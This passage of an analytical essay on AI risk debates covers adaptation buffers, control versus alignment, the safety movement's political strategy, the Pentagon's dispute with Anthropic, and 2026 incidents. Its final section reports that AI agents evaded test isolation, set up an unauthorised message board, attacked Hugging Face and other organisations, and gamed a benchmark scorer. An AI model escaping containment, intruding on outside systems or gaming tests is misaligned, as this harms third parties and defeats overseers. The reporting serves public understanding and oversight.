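Kapoor and Narayanan object to restricting access largely on practical grounds. Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, inspectors, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, and was feasible only because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they say publicly available models are at most a few months behind the frontier. To keep a dangerous capability out of reach, governments would have to license releases and restrict open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. A single discovery that made training cheaper could still defeat these controls.

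They see computer security as a more hopeful precedent. When worms first spread across the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading websites. Defenders responded with better patching, automated testing and rewards for people who reported flaws. Tools that find flaws far faster than any unaided person have been freely available for years. They came to be used mainly for defence, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

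The precedent is encouraging, but it comes from organisations that could use the tools. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI may again upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are at real risk. They call the industry effort Project Glasswing and OpenAI's cybersecurity grants important but insufficient. They also accept that restricting access might help briefly.

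They admit that resilience is politically difficult, because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict a company with a single order. They report that the federal government has taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides support, such as transparency and auditing. Their preferred defence against a fast-moving danger therefore depends on the slow institutions that feature in their forecasts. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) gives governments a more selfish reason to act, arguing that the countries that gain most from AI over the long run may be those that handle its accidents and disruptions best.

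The AI Futures Project doubts that wider access to AI makes governments more able to respond. For example, a government that wanted to tighten sanctions on terrorists after an attack would find this easier with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies. The project also denies wanting to ban open models while leaving companies unregulated. It expects the companies' models to become dangerous much sooner and would regulate those first.

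### The time before a capability spreads

AI governance researchers argued for adaptation before either side published its 2025 forecast. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argued that controlling which systems exist and who gets them becomes harder as the number of developers grows. They proposed also reducing the harm expected from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. The paper is evidence against the claim that the community left adaptation out, but it doesn't show that the community's forecasts gave adaptation enough weight.

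Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, put the idea in terms of time in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She notes that the best model at any moment costs more and more to train, while matching a fixed level of ability quickly gets cheaper. A government can therefore monitor the frontier by watching a few huge computing clusters, but to stop novices from making a known weapon, it must watch more and more people as the necessary computing gets cheaper.

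Toner calls the time between a capability appearing in frontier models and becoming widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this time, people know what bad actors will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. She supports government efforts to lengthen the buffer, both by delaying wide access a little and by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier.

Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. If defenders start preparing only when a capability appears at the frontier, they have about four months before open models catch up. A clear warning a year earlier would give them 16 months. The table shows how much the extra year would help with a hypothetical security upgrade, depending on how long it takes half of the remaining machines to receive it.

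| Time for half of the remaining machines to get the upgrade | Still exposed after 4 months | Still exposed after 16 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6% | Almost none |
| 6 months | 63% | 16% |
| 12 months | 79% | 40% |

Four months is probably enough to fix popular software that updates itself, distribute masks already in a warehouse, or write a plan for recovering from a large attack. It isn't enough to modernise most hospitals' computers or build a national network for detecting disease, and a new vaccine can take many years. These slower projects have to begin before anyone has demonstrated the danger. Toner thought models able to help novices create known pathogens were already close enough to justify starting work on defences.

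The four-month figure is an average, and the lag for a particular dangerous capability could be longer or shorter. A criminal group that can rent many chips will be able to run a large open model before a lone attacker with a laptop can. The lag gives defenders no extra time if attackers can steal a closed model or get past its safeguards.

Toner doesn't claim that buffers will always be long enough, and she is pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and international conflict. She also excludes AI takeover from her argument. She is much less confident that people could adapt to it over time, because they have long experience of bad actors getting more powerful tools but none of machines cleverer than themselves. The delay before open models catch up with frontier models also gives no protection when the frontier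 model itself is the dangerous system. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to OpenAI.

Toner criticises how people argue for limits on the spread of AI. They often talk about terrorists, but when she presses them, many turn out to be at least as worried about takeover and to want delays of only a year or two. She suspects they talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable. Outsiders then hear a demand for permanent and invasive controls, and the advocates lose credibility they could have kept by explaining what they meant.

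### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can control AI even if researchers never learn to give it the right values. They favour auditing before release, monitoring during use, and limits on what each system can access. They accept that alignment makes models less harmful, but think it can't prevent misuse, because a model often lacks information about how its output will be used. They compare this with phishing, where criminals use fake emails to steal passwords. Making it harder to write emails would mostly hurt honest people, so the best defences are spam filters, secure browsers and training.

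The AI Futures Project agrees that control is valuable while AI is near human level. In the *AI 2027* ending where humanity survives, a mediocre control system helps people gain time. The forecasters expect such measures to fail against much cleverer AI, and compare the problem with espionage. A spy agency has to worry about the loyalty of its own staff, however good its computer security is, whereas an email company building a spam filter can assume it has no enemies inside the company.

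The comparison explains why defenders would want AIs they can trust, but spy agencies also watch their staff and limit what each of them knows. Control and alignment therefore complement each other as long as people can understand what they are monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor think people will continue to understand it, while the forecasters think they eventually won't. This is mostly the same disagreement they have about superintelligence.

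The two sides also disagree about how to treat a danger that may not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk "speculative" if research might show that it is zero, and they regard catastrophic misalignment as the most speculative risk they discuss. Their example of a speculative risk is an asteroid that seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until further measurements settled the question. They contrast the asteroid with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to remove the uncertainty.

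The AI Futures Project interprets this as advice to give speculative risks low priority, though Narayanan and Kapoor do not explicitly recommend this. It replies that forecasters also disagree widely about nuclear war. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the middle half of estimates for the chance of one by 2050 ranges from 16% to 40%. It also notes that some people in early 2020 thought a pandemic depended on too many unproven assumptions to prepare for.

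The distinction is more useful than that reply suggests, but it can't justify waiting. Suppose there is an even chance that the true risk from misaligned AI is zero and an even chance that it is 10%. Anyone who has to decide today then faces a 5% risk, the same as if the risk were known to be 5%. The uncertainty makes research more valuable, because it could show that expensive precautions are unnecessary or that they are urgent. Until it does, any precaution worth taking against a known 5% risk is worth taking against this one.

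Narayanan and Kapoor also see no need to plan for what comes after the long period of normal AI that they expect, since people will be better placed to prepare when they get there. The AI Futures Project responds by citing problems that earlier generations could have eased, including climate change, antibiotic resistance and the housing shortage. These examples are selective, because people seldom remember preparations for something that never happened. But some precautions are useful under either forecast, and both sides support whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation. The AI Futures Project calls its opponents about 75% allies.

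### How to tell whether defence is keeping up

Tests of how well an AI model attacks computers don't measure how well defences are keeping up. A new model might break into twice as many practice systems as the last one while real organisations become safer, because defenders used it first. Organisations could also become less safe if companies protected their own products but hospitals were left unprotected.

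A better test would compare how quickly fixes reach hospitals, utilities and small agencies with how quickly attackers start to exploit the same flaws. If fixes reach most of these organisations first, and keep doing so as open models improve, defence is keeping up. Independent teams authorised to attack such organisations using the best available models should also find it harder each year to break in, and the organisations should recover faster when a team succeeds. Few real attacks would be weaker evidence, since attackers may not have tried yet.

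None of this would settle Kokotajlo's worry that the defensive AI itself may be untrustworthy. Developers could test that by hiding sabotage in an AI's work and asking people to find it with help from another company's models. If people found less of the sabotage as the AIs improved, Buterin's second-strongest AI would be much less reassuring, even if it could install many lamps and filters.

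## Whether the movement misjudged governments and companies

Defending a country against AI takes money and laws, so campaigners from the AI-safety community have spent years trying to persuade governments that the danger is real. Some critics think the campaigners misjudged their audience. An official or investor who hears that AI will soon be immensely powerful and dangerous may remember only that it will be powerful, and try to get it before anyone else does.

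### From warnings to AI companies

Landau-Taylor (2025) made this case in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, published in Palladium more than a year before his history of predicted apocalypses. He was a former insider who had been active on LessWrong and had organised community members until about 2016.

He argues that the community helped create the companies it now fears. Peter Thiel, the first investor in DeepMind, donated to Yudkowsky's institute and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Jaan Tallinn, the most important rationalist donor, also invested early. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference and co-founded OpenAI months later. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Dario and Daniela Amodei cited ideas about alignment when they left OpenAI in 2021 to start Anthropic, in which Bankman-Fried's FTX soon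 invested $500 million. Leading effective altruists also openly helped AI companies recruit from 2015 to 2022.

Landau-Taylor says people foresaw this. In 2013 he asked two leading rationalists why raising awareness would help when it might inspire others to speed up the research. As he remembers it, both found this entirely plausible, but neither explained why the benefits would outweigh that risk. He expected campaigners to repeat the mistake with governments. If they convinced the US government that AI was the key to humanity's future, he thought, it would pay for military research and probably employ the same researchers. It had funded military research on other powerful technologies for a century.

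The investments and meetings show that the community helped found these companies, but others might have founded similar ones without it. Google already had a deep-learning team when it bought DeepMind, and Google researchers invented the transformer. Suppose a race between AI companies by 2025 was 90% likely with the community's involvement and 70% likely without it. Given that the race happened, there is then about a 22% chance that it would not have happened without the community. If the 70% figure were 30% instead, that chance would be about 67%. Nobody knows the right figure, but the community probably had more influence on who joined the race, and when, than on whether there would be one.

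The same test reduces the credit campaigners can take for safety institutes and laws. Some regulation would almost certainly have come anyway, as it did in China and the European Union. The community has a better claim to have shaped what the rules cover. A legislature worried only about fraud and privacy would probably not have required reports of models that deceive their developers, as California's does. Landau-Taylor can hardly deny this influence, because he complains that organisations funded by Open Philanthropy increasingly help write state laws.

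His forecast about governments is hard to judge because it was conditional. The Pentagon has bought a good deal of AI since January 2025, but private companies still do the leading research, and campaigners haven't convinced Washington that AI is too dangerous to leave to those companies.

### Whether delay would help

Landau-Taylor also objects to "buying time", the one policy he thinks most of the movement agrees on. He believes American institutions are getting less competent, so if AGI arrived five or ten years later, the government would probably be worse at handling it. He would rather people worked on improving institutions in general, partly because he sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon.

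Readers on LessWrong replied that he had misunderstood what the time was for. Most people they knew wanted it for alignment research, which accumulates, whereas institutions can get worse as well as better. This is a good answer, but his worry still matters because somebody has to use the research. Suppose a delay raises the chance that researchers solve alignment from 30% to 45%, but lowers the chance that governments and companies apply the solution from 60% to 45%. The chance of both rises only from 18% to about 20%, so the delay helps very little. If the chance that they apply it falls to 35% instead, the chance of both drops to about 16%, and the delay does slight harm.

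Some of the more pessimistic readers doubted that even a century of work would solve alignment. They saw a short delay as valuable mainly if it led to a long one, perhaps long enough to produce smarter researchers. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's page for *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* was more hopeful. They expected accidents that do damage without wiping anyone out, and thought slower development would give people more time to learn from each one. Krakovna questioned a similar hope during the pandemic, and Landau-Taylor's view of American institutions gives another reason to doubt it.

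One LessWrong reader pointed out that many of the policy organisations he criticises don't campaign for a pause. They want transparency, more safety research and preparation for international agreements, all of which could be useful whenever AGI arrives. Another thought that a government that funded both safety and capabilities research would still help safety more, because the world then spent only about $0.1 billion on safety and $200 billion on capabilities. The safety figure looks too low, since Coefficient Giving alone committed more than three times as much in 2025. But even if the true figure were $0.5 billion, an extra $10 billion for each would multiply safety spending by 21 and raise capabilities spending by only 5%. The argument's weak point is its assumption that a government would divide the money evenly, since one that believes it is in a race has little reason to.

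The LessWrong member who posted the essay strongly disagreed with many parts of it but called it the best sociological account of the movement he had seen. Another reader thought that Yudkowsky was no better than average at understanding politics, and that his writing attracted people with the same weakness. Someone else replied by citing a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote in 2017, which seemed to anticipate how little influence safety-minded employees would have at a company like OpenAI. One good prediction is relevant evidence, but it doesn't settle the matter.

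### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

On 2 March 2026 Casey Mock, who writes the newsletter Tomorrow's Mess, compared Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to a six-year-old who has seen McDonald's advertisements all his life and then passes a restaurant. In the extracts reproduced in New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026), Mock argues that rationalists and effective altruists had told everyone for years that whoever controls AI controls the future, and that once policymakers accepted this, it became harder to argue for treating AI as a normal technology under normal rules. Mock also says that rationalists expect powerful people to understand and pursue their own interests, and so can't account for bad faith, impulsiveness or petty rivalry.

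Gary Marcus, a critic of language models, quoted the essay at length and agreed with it. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he says that people who warned of imminent AGI gave AI companies free publicity and helped convince the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. He is more careful about Hegseth, writing that Hegseth's aggression was "perhaps in part" due to the hype.

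The dispute began over a contract. *The future we feared is already here*, in the Oman Observer, reports that Anthropic agreed in July 2025 to integrate Claude into military operations, on condition that nobody used it for mass surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon came to see these limits as a company's attempt to control its operations, and wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Talks broke down over a clause that barred using Claude to analyse commercial data in bulk. The Pentagon could buy such data legally, but could also use it for mass surveillance of Americans.

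Hegseth gave Anthropic until five o'clock on a Friday to give way and threatened to designate it a "supply chain risk", a label the government usually reserves for companies run by foreign adversaries. jasmi.news' *AI vs. the pentagon* reports that Dario Amodei refused the day before the deadline. McBeth's (2026) *Anthropic & the Fight to Avoid AI Abuse* records that Hegseth used X on 27 February to announce the designation and demand "full, unrestricted access" for every lawful purpose. OpenAI signed its own agreement within hours of the breakdown, although Mint's *‘Unprecedented and unlawful’* reports that Sam Altman told the department that enforcing the designation would be very bad for the industry and the country.

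The formal designation followed on 3 March under two laws, and Anthropic challenged it in two courts, one for each law. *Breaking Down Amicus Briefs in Anthropic’s Fight with the Pentagon* (Lima-Strong and Hendrix, 2026) describes support for Anthropic from nearly 50 employees of Google and OpenAI, former secretaries of the Navy and Air Force, and civil-liberties groups. The courts reached opposite results. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) and *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (Steptoe, 2026) attribute this to differences between the laws.

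| | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | A defence procurement statute, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Must the supplier have a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld, by two votes to one |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk because of "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic" for criticising it, and that it had no good reason to think the company would sabotage its model (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). Kelley reports that the ruling called the designation unlawful retaliation (2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was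 ‘illegal and baseless’*).

The judges in Washington asked only whether the Pentagon's fears were reasonable. They noted that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. A refusal during a real operation might lead to deaths. The majority accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), but thought its intentions irrelevant under this law. In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse thought the court would probably agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

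None of this shows that warnings about superintelligence influenced Hegseth. The two courts describe a customer who wanted an obedient supplier and a government that punished a critic, and either could happen with an ordinary product. Raul (2026), who had signed a brief for Anthropic, adds in *Trump’s Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* that the administration was hostile to anything it considered "woke" regulation. He also reports that the military had relied on Claude for missions in Venezuela and Iran and that Hegseth called the technology "exquisite", so officials had seen its value for themselves and didn't need warnings about superintelligence to recognize it.

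The timing also gives Mock's charge little support. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose writer is engaged to an Anthropic employee, reports that officials took safety more seriously in 2026 after seeing a new frontier model. This suggests that AI's capabilities influenced them more than campaigners' arguments did. Vance's speech is compatible with a weaker version of the charge, in which officials accept that AI will be enormously powerful but ignore the claim that it will be dangerous, though they could have heard about its power from any AI company.

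The Pentagon gave up Claude and bought from a competitor, which counts against Marcus's claim that governments wanted the technology enough to take it by force. The Pentagon may have hoped that the threat alone would work. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that it is still interested in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cybersecurity abilities. In the same report, 17 former officials call the designation a pretext because Hegseth announced it four days before he formally made it.

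The closest thing to direct evidence came months after the decision. *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a think tank aligned with Trump urged the court not to rehear the case and pointed to Anthropic's own statements about the threats from frontier AI. Opponents can therefore use a company's warnings against it, which is a real drawback of issuing them, but this doesn't explain what Hegseth did in February. Better evidence would be messages or testimony in which officials gave such warnings as a reason for wanting unrestricted access.

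Mock's claim about a blind spot also needs qualifying. Platformer notes that Amodei had written about what an authoritarian government could do with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic also included limits on both in its contract seven months before the dispute, so the company evidently did consider that people in power might misuse AI. It may have been less prepared for the punishment, or it may have expected to lose the contract and thought the limits were worth the loss.

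The dispute is better evidence against a different belief, that a careful company can set the terms on which governments use AI. Anthropic had some of the best models and considerable public support, but the Pentagon had another supplier within hours. If several companies can provide a similar service, a buyer who dislikes one company's conditions needs only one other company to accept the buyer's terms.

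### Criticism from inside the community

Members of the community had made similar criticisms for years. In 2022 Katja Grace, who is known for her surveys of AI researchers, complained that people who feared extinction from AI had hardly considered trying to slow it down. Many assumed that someone else would always race ahead. Grace answered that societies have held back other tempting technologies, such as human cloning, and that there is no point in winning a race to build AI if the AI would kill the winner.

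Her complaint is nearly the opposite of Landau-Taylor's. She thought the community was too pessimistic about political action, while he thinks it is naive about what governments will do once they take an interest. Both could be right about different people or different years, so a critic who says the movement "misread politics" should specify which mistake they mean.

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, came closer to Landau-Taylor's view. He told an audience of effective altruists that their movement is good at thinking about the distant future but treats the next 20 years of politics as less relevant. He said people who try to influence national policy can no longer aim simply for a large effect, because the effect may be harmful. Like Landau-Taylor, he compared them with environmentalists who opposed nuclear power and so, in his view, made climate change worse. He thought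 AI-safety campaigners might similarly speed up AI, concentrate power over it, or pass rules that hinder safety work.

In a 2024 survey of 17 prominent AI-safety experts, the main complaints were that the community was too insular and argued too theoretically. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* ("normies" are people outside the subculture) reports Ngo's answer that the community relied too much on fundraising and back-room deals, which outsiders find hard to distinguish from a pursuit of power. Daniel Filan, a researcher at METR, said that if people very worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies, "you might think that something was going wrong."

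This is some evidence that the community can see its own faults, but it doesn't show that the community corrects them. People inside it disagree about what the correction should be.

Gabriel Alfour argued in 2026 that campaigners had never plainly told most policymakers about the risk of extinction, so they had no grounds for concluding that they couldn't persuade policymakers. If he is right, Mock's story becomes harder to believe, because campaigners can't have excited politicians with a message they withheld. Politicians could still have heard it from newspapers or company executives, perhaps without the frightening part.

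Some testimony supports Alfour's view. The head of a French AI-safety think tank estimated in mid-2026 that at least a third of the policymakers it had met in international forums lacked the most basic awareness of the problem. Around ten organisations, most of which had publicly called for "red lines" on AI, left every specific risk out of their draft of a joint submission to an international consultation because they feared that officials would stop reading. The French group hesitated for two weeks and then sent its own submission. This is the experience of one person whose job is to lobby policymakers, but it is a fairly clear case of campaigners hiding what worried them most.

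By the same campaigner's count, 40 members of the US Congress have publicly discussed AGI or loss of control, and the number has doubled about every five and a half months. At that rate, it would pass half of Congress in about 15 months. But the growth is mostly in members who have mentioned the subject, since the campaigner thought only about three took the problem seriously enough to act on it.

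ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, has spoken frankly to British politicians about the risk of extinction. By its own count, it had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians by May 2025, and more than 100 supported its campaign by that December. These figures suggest that politicians will listen to such warnings. They don't show how many would vote for a costly law, since signing a statement commits them to very little and those who accept a briefing may already be sympathetic.

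Research on voters also suggests that persuasion has modest effects. In one study, ten-minute doorstep conversations shifted attitudes by about 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move the median person to about the 53rd percentile. A minister's adviser with 20 other priorities may be no easier to persuade, so campaigners would need many conversations, and it would help if other people made the same case independently.

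### A plan that needs a treaty

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* treated most institutions as unimportant to the outcome. Its July 2026 scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, depends on an agreement between the United States and China by 2029, so it cannot be criticized for leaving politics out.

The scenario's name comes from a ranking by Ryan Greenblatt, who worked on it. Under Plan D, which roughly matches today's world, perhaps ten people inside each AI company try to put safety measures in place. Under Plan A, governments enforce a strong international agreement and slow AI down. Greenblatt tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A, though he now expects Plan A to reduce the risk by less.

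Those are conditional forecasts. If the agreement has a 10% chance and the alternative is Plan D, Greenblatt's original figures give an overall risk of about 41%. If it has a 30% chance, they give about 34%. Each ten-point increase in the chance of an agreement lowers the risk by nearly four percentage points, which would make diplomacy very valuable even if it usually failed. How reassuring Plan A is also depends on how likely it is.

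The agreement would also have to last. If it had to hold from 2029 to 2040 and had a 10% chance of collapsing each year, its chance of surviving would be 31%. That period includes at least two American presidential elections. Mock's criticism applies here with some force, because a plan that works only while both governments have sensible leaders can fail when either gets an impulsive one. Inspections and penalties could make the agreement less dependent on good leaders, but each government would first have to accept them.

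The head of the French think tank has a different objection, that Greenblatt's ranking treats political will as something the world either has or lacks, when campaigners could be trying to create it. This seems fair, because a scenario can show what an agreement should contain and why it would help, yet give campaigners little idea of how to get one. *Plan A* therefore answers the charge that forecasters ignore politics much better than the charge that they misjudge politicians.

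### Looking for a broader public

Transformer argues that campaigners will need many more allies, because experts working in private have not got the regulation they wanted. The campaigners also face rich opponents, such as Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by investors and AI executives. It has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First says that Congress will legislate on AI in some form, and that organised groups of voters will shape the result.

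At present the movement has few such voters. A protest against the AI race in San Francisco in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men. Yet Americans in general strongly dislike AI. In an NBC News poll, they viewed it less favorably, on balance, than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. They worry about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance. In a 2025 poll by Seismic, existential risk ranked last among AI concerns in every demographic group. The community can therefore take only limited credit or blame for public opinion, since people who are angry about losing work to AI would probably be angry even if LessWrong had never existed.

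McCoy and others want to build a coalition around these everyday concerns. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that such a coalition would drop existential risk as soon as the issue became inconvenient. He thinks the community's main assets are its expertise and the vague public support for regulation, and that a badly run popular movement could damage both.

Both arguments depend on probabilities that nobody knows, but an example shows how they fit together. Suppose campaigners acting alone have a 5% chance of passing a law against catastrophic risks, while a broad coalition has a 40% chance of passing some AI law. The coalition is the better choice if its law would keep the campaigners' provisions more than one time in eight. Leicht is right that popular demands such as a ban on new data centres may do little about superintelligence, but at these odds the coalition can still be the better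 choice even if its law would usually omit those provisions.

Louder campaigning may also encourage violence. In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had written about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages on the online forum of the protest group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that decades of climate activism have not led to comparable violence against oil executives, and that political organising gives angry people a better alternative to violence. The comparison is somewhat reassuring, but few climate campaigners say that a handful of companies may kill everyone within a few years.

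Some of the community's best-known members have already changed course. Yudkowsky and Soares, who long regarded persuading the public as a distraction, met Senator Bernie Sanders in February 2026, and Soares spoke at the San Francisco protest. Sanders came to the issue of superintelligence through his career-long opposition to the power of billionaires, so his reasons for distrusting AI companies are very different from the rationalists'. Their alliance will be tested when a bill offers only one side what it wants.

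## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and the response to them

Until 2026, arguments about how the world would react to dangerous AI had to rely mostly on imagined scenarios and analogies such as Covid-19. That year, AI agents (models that use tools to carry out long tasks with little supervision) broke into the computers of real organisations without anyone telling them to. These break-ins partly tested several earlier predictions.

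### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another, but they got around both restrictions, set up an unauthorised message board, and attacked Hugging Face and later part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mainly blames an internal research model that the company never meant to release.

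OpenAI let two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research investigate on its premises for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so at most about 6% used the board. But of the 533 agents active on it during the main part of the attack, more than 90% quickly joined.

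The agents were trying to pass their test. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and some of these were probably impossible. These 198 tasks, 22% of the total, made up 93% of those discussed on the board. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the automated scorer to check their methods. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained them nothing. An employee who helped write Hugging Face's analysis said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026).

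The lack of malice is only partly reassuring. Some agents wrote that they were attacking an outside company without permission, but continued. Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. The attackers ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Outsiders can check only part of this account. METR and Redwood took no payment, and they say they disclosed any removals by OpenAI that were important to their conclusions. But OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, and they did not verify OpenAI's own report. Almost everything known about the weeks before July therefore comes from OpenAI.

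### Break-ins at other organisations

Other companies then searched their records. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, reports that Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its agents and Meta disclosed one. OpenAI also acknowledged that its agents had hacked a German wiki and been active on RubyGems, a widely used software repository. Researchers said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages there, while OpenAI called the agents' actions benign.

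Agents also made unexpected visits to several US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes agents that found access keys for Department of Education data but collected only public information. In another case, agents took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet without being asked to. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026). That total probably includes both serious and trivial intrusions.

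A minor case in Australia may be the most revealing. In June, an OpenAI agent collecting data on public health spending got into a non-public statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. OpenAI says the agent saw no patient records. The agent was doing ordinary research, so the break-in can't be explained as a hacking test that got out of hand.

### How long people took to notice

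OpenAI's published timeline and Australian parliamentary documents make it possible to measure some of the delays.

| From | To | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents first use OpenAI's systems as a message board, 12 May | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate, 19 July | 68 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face's servers begins, 11 July | Hugging Face discloses it, 16 July | 5 days |
| OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, 20 July | OpenAI says so publicly, 21 July | 1 day |
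| An agent enters the Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI has a record of the intrusion, by 12 August | Up to 55 days |
| OpenAI has a record of the intrusion, by 12 August | OpenAI emails the Australian government, 10 September | At least 29 days |
| OpenAI emails the Australian government, 10 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office, 19 September | 9 days |

The longest delays came before anyone understood that something was wrong. In late May, one of OpenAI's teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who dealt with a related breakdown in early July did not realise what this meant. They repaired the system, which wiped the board, and restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had built another board. Hugging Face, meanwhile, had reported the attack to the police without knowing who was behind it (The Record's *OpenAI models behind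 breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

OpenAI emailed the Australian government 84 days after the intrusion, or 83 by Australian dates, since the intrusion happened on 19 June there. OpenAI had known about the intrusion for at least a third of that time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the sequence from emails and texts. OpenAI sent its notice to an inbox that staff checked once a day, and Sam Altman had met the deputy prime minister nine days earlier without mentioning the intrusion, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*.

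At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, apologised and said that staff had treated the intrusion as a technical problem. TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza* reports that the company told the state government of New South Wales about another break-in within 48 hours. The earlier delay was at least 29 days, which suggests that a company can quickly learn from public embarrassment to report break-ins sooner.

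### Promises, pauses and laws

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model improves by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, but said that some research continued. In September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and the company again stopped training its most capable models. It resumed on 1 October, 11 days after that pause began (ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*), and the public learned this three weeks later.

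Between the two pauses, alarm spread well beyond the industry. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. On 12 September Dario Amodei called for slower and more careful development in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* relays a report that senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill largely because of Coxon's resignation. That came seven weeks after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. The break-ins may have made the senators more receptive, but it apparently took a frightened insider's resignation to get them to negotiate.

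Most of what followed was voluntary or unfinished. The table gives the position in late November or early December 2026.

| Measure | Legally binding? | Position |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses | No | The September pause ended on 1 October |
| White House accord on internal and external safety audits, September | No | Signed by the heads of six companies |
| AI Kill Switch Act, introduced 23 July | If passed | In a House committee |
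| American AI Security Act, introduced 10 November | If passed | In House committees |
| Australian regulator and compulsory incident reports, announced 10 November | Once enacted | Legislation planned for 2027 |
| American ballot measures to restrict data centres | In general, yes | Voters passed more than 40 |

The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems offered to outsiders and incidents outside structured testing. The attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began inside a structured test and mainly involved an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not cover it.

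The American AI Security Act has a similar gap. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it would require a government review before a company releases a powerful model. A company could still run an unreleased model internally without that review. The AI Futures Project had argued that companies' own models would become dangerous well before openly available ones, and neither bill fully addresses that danger.

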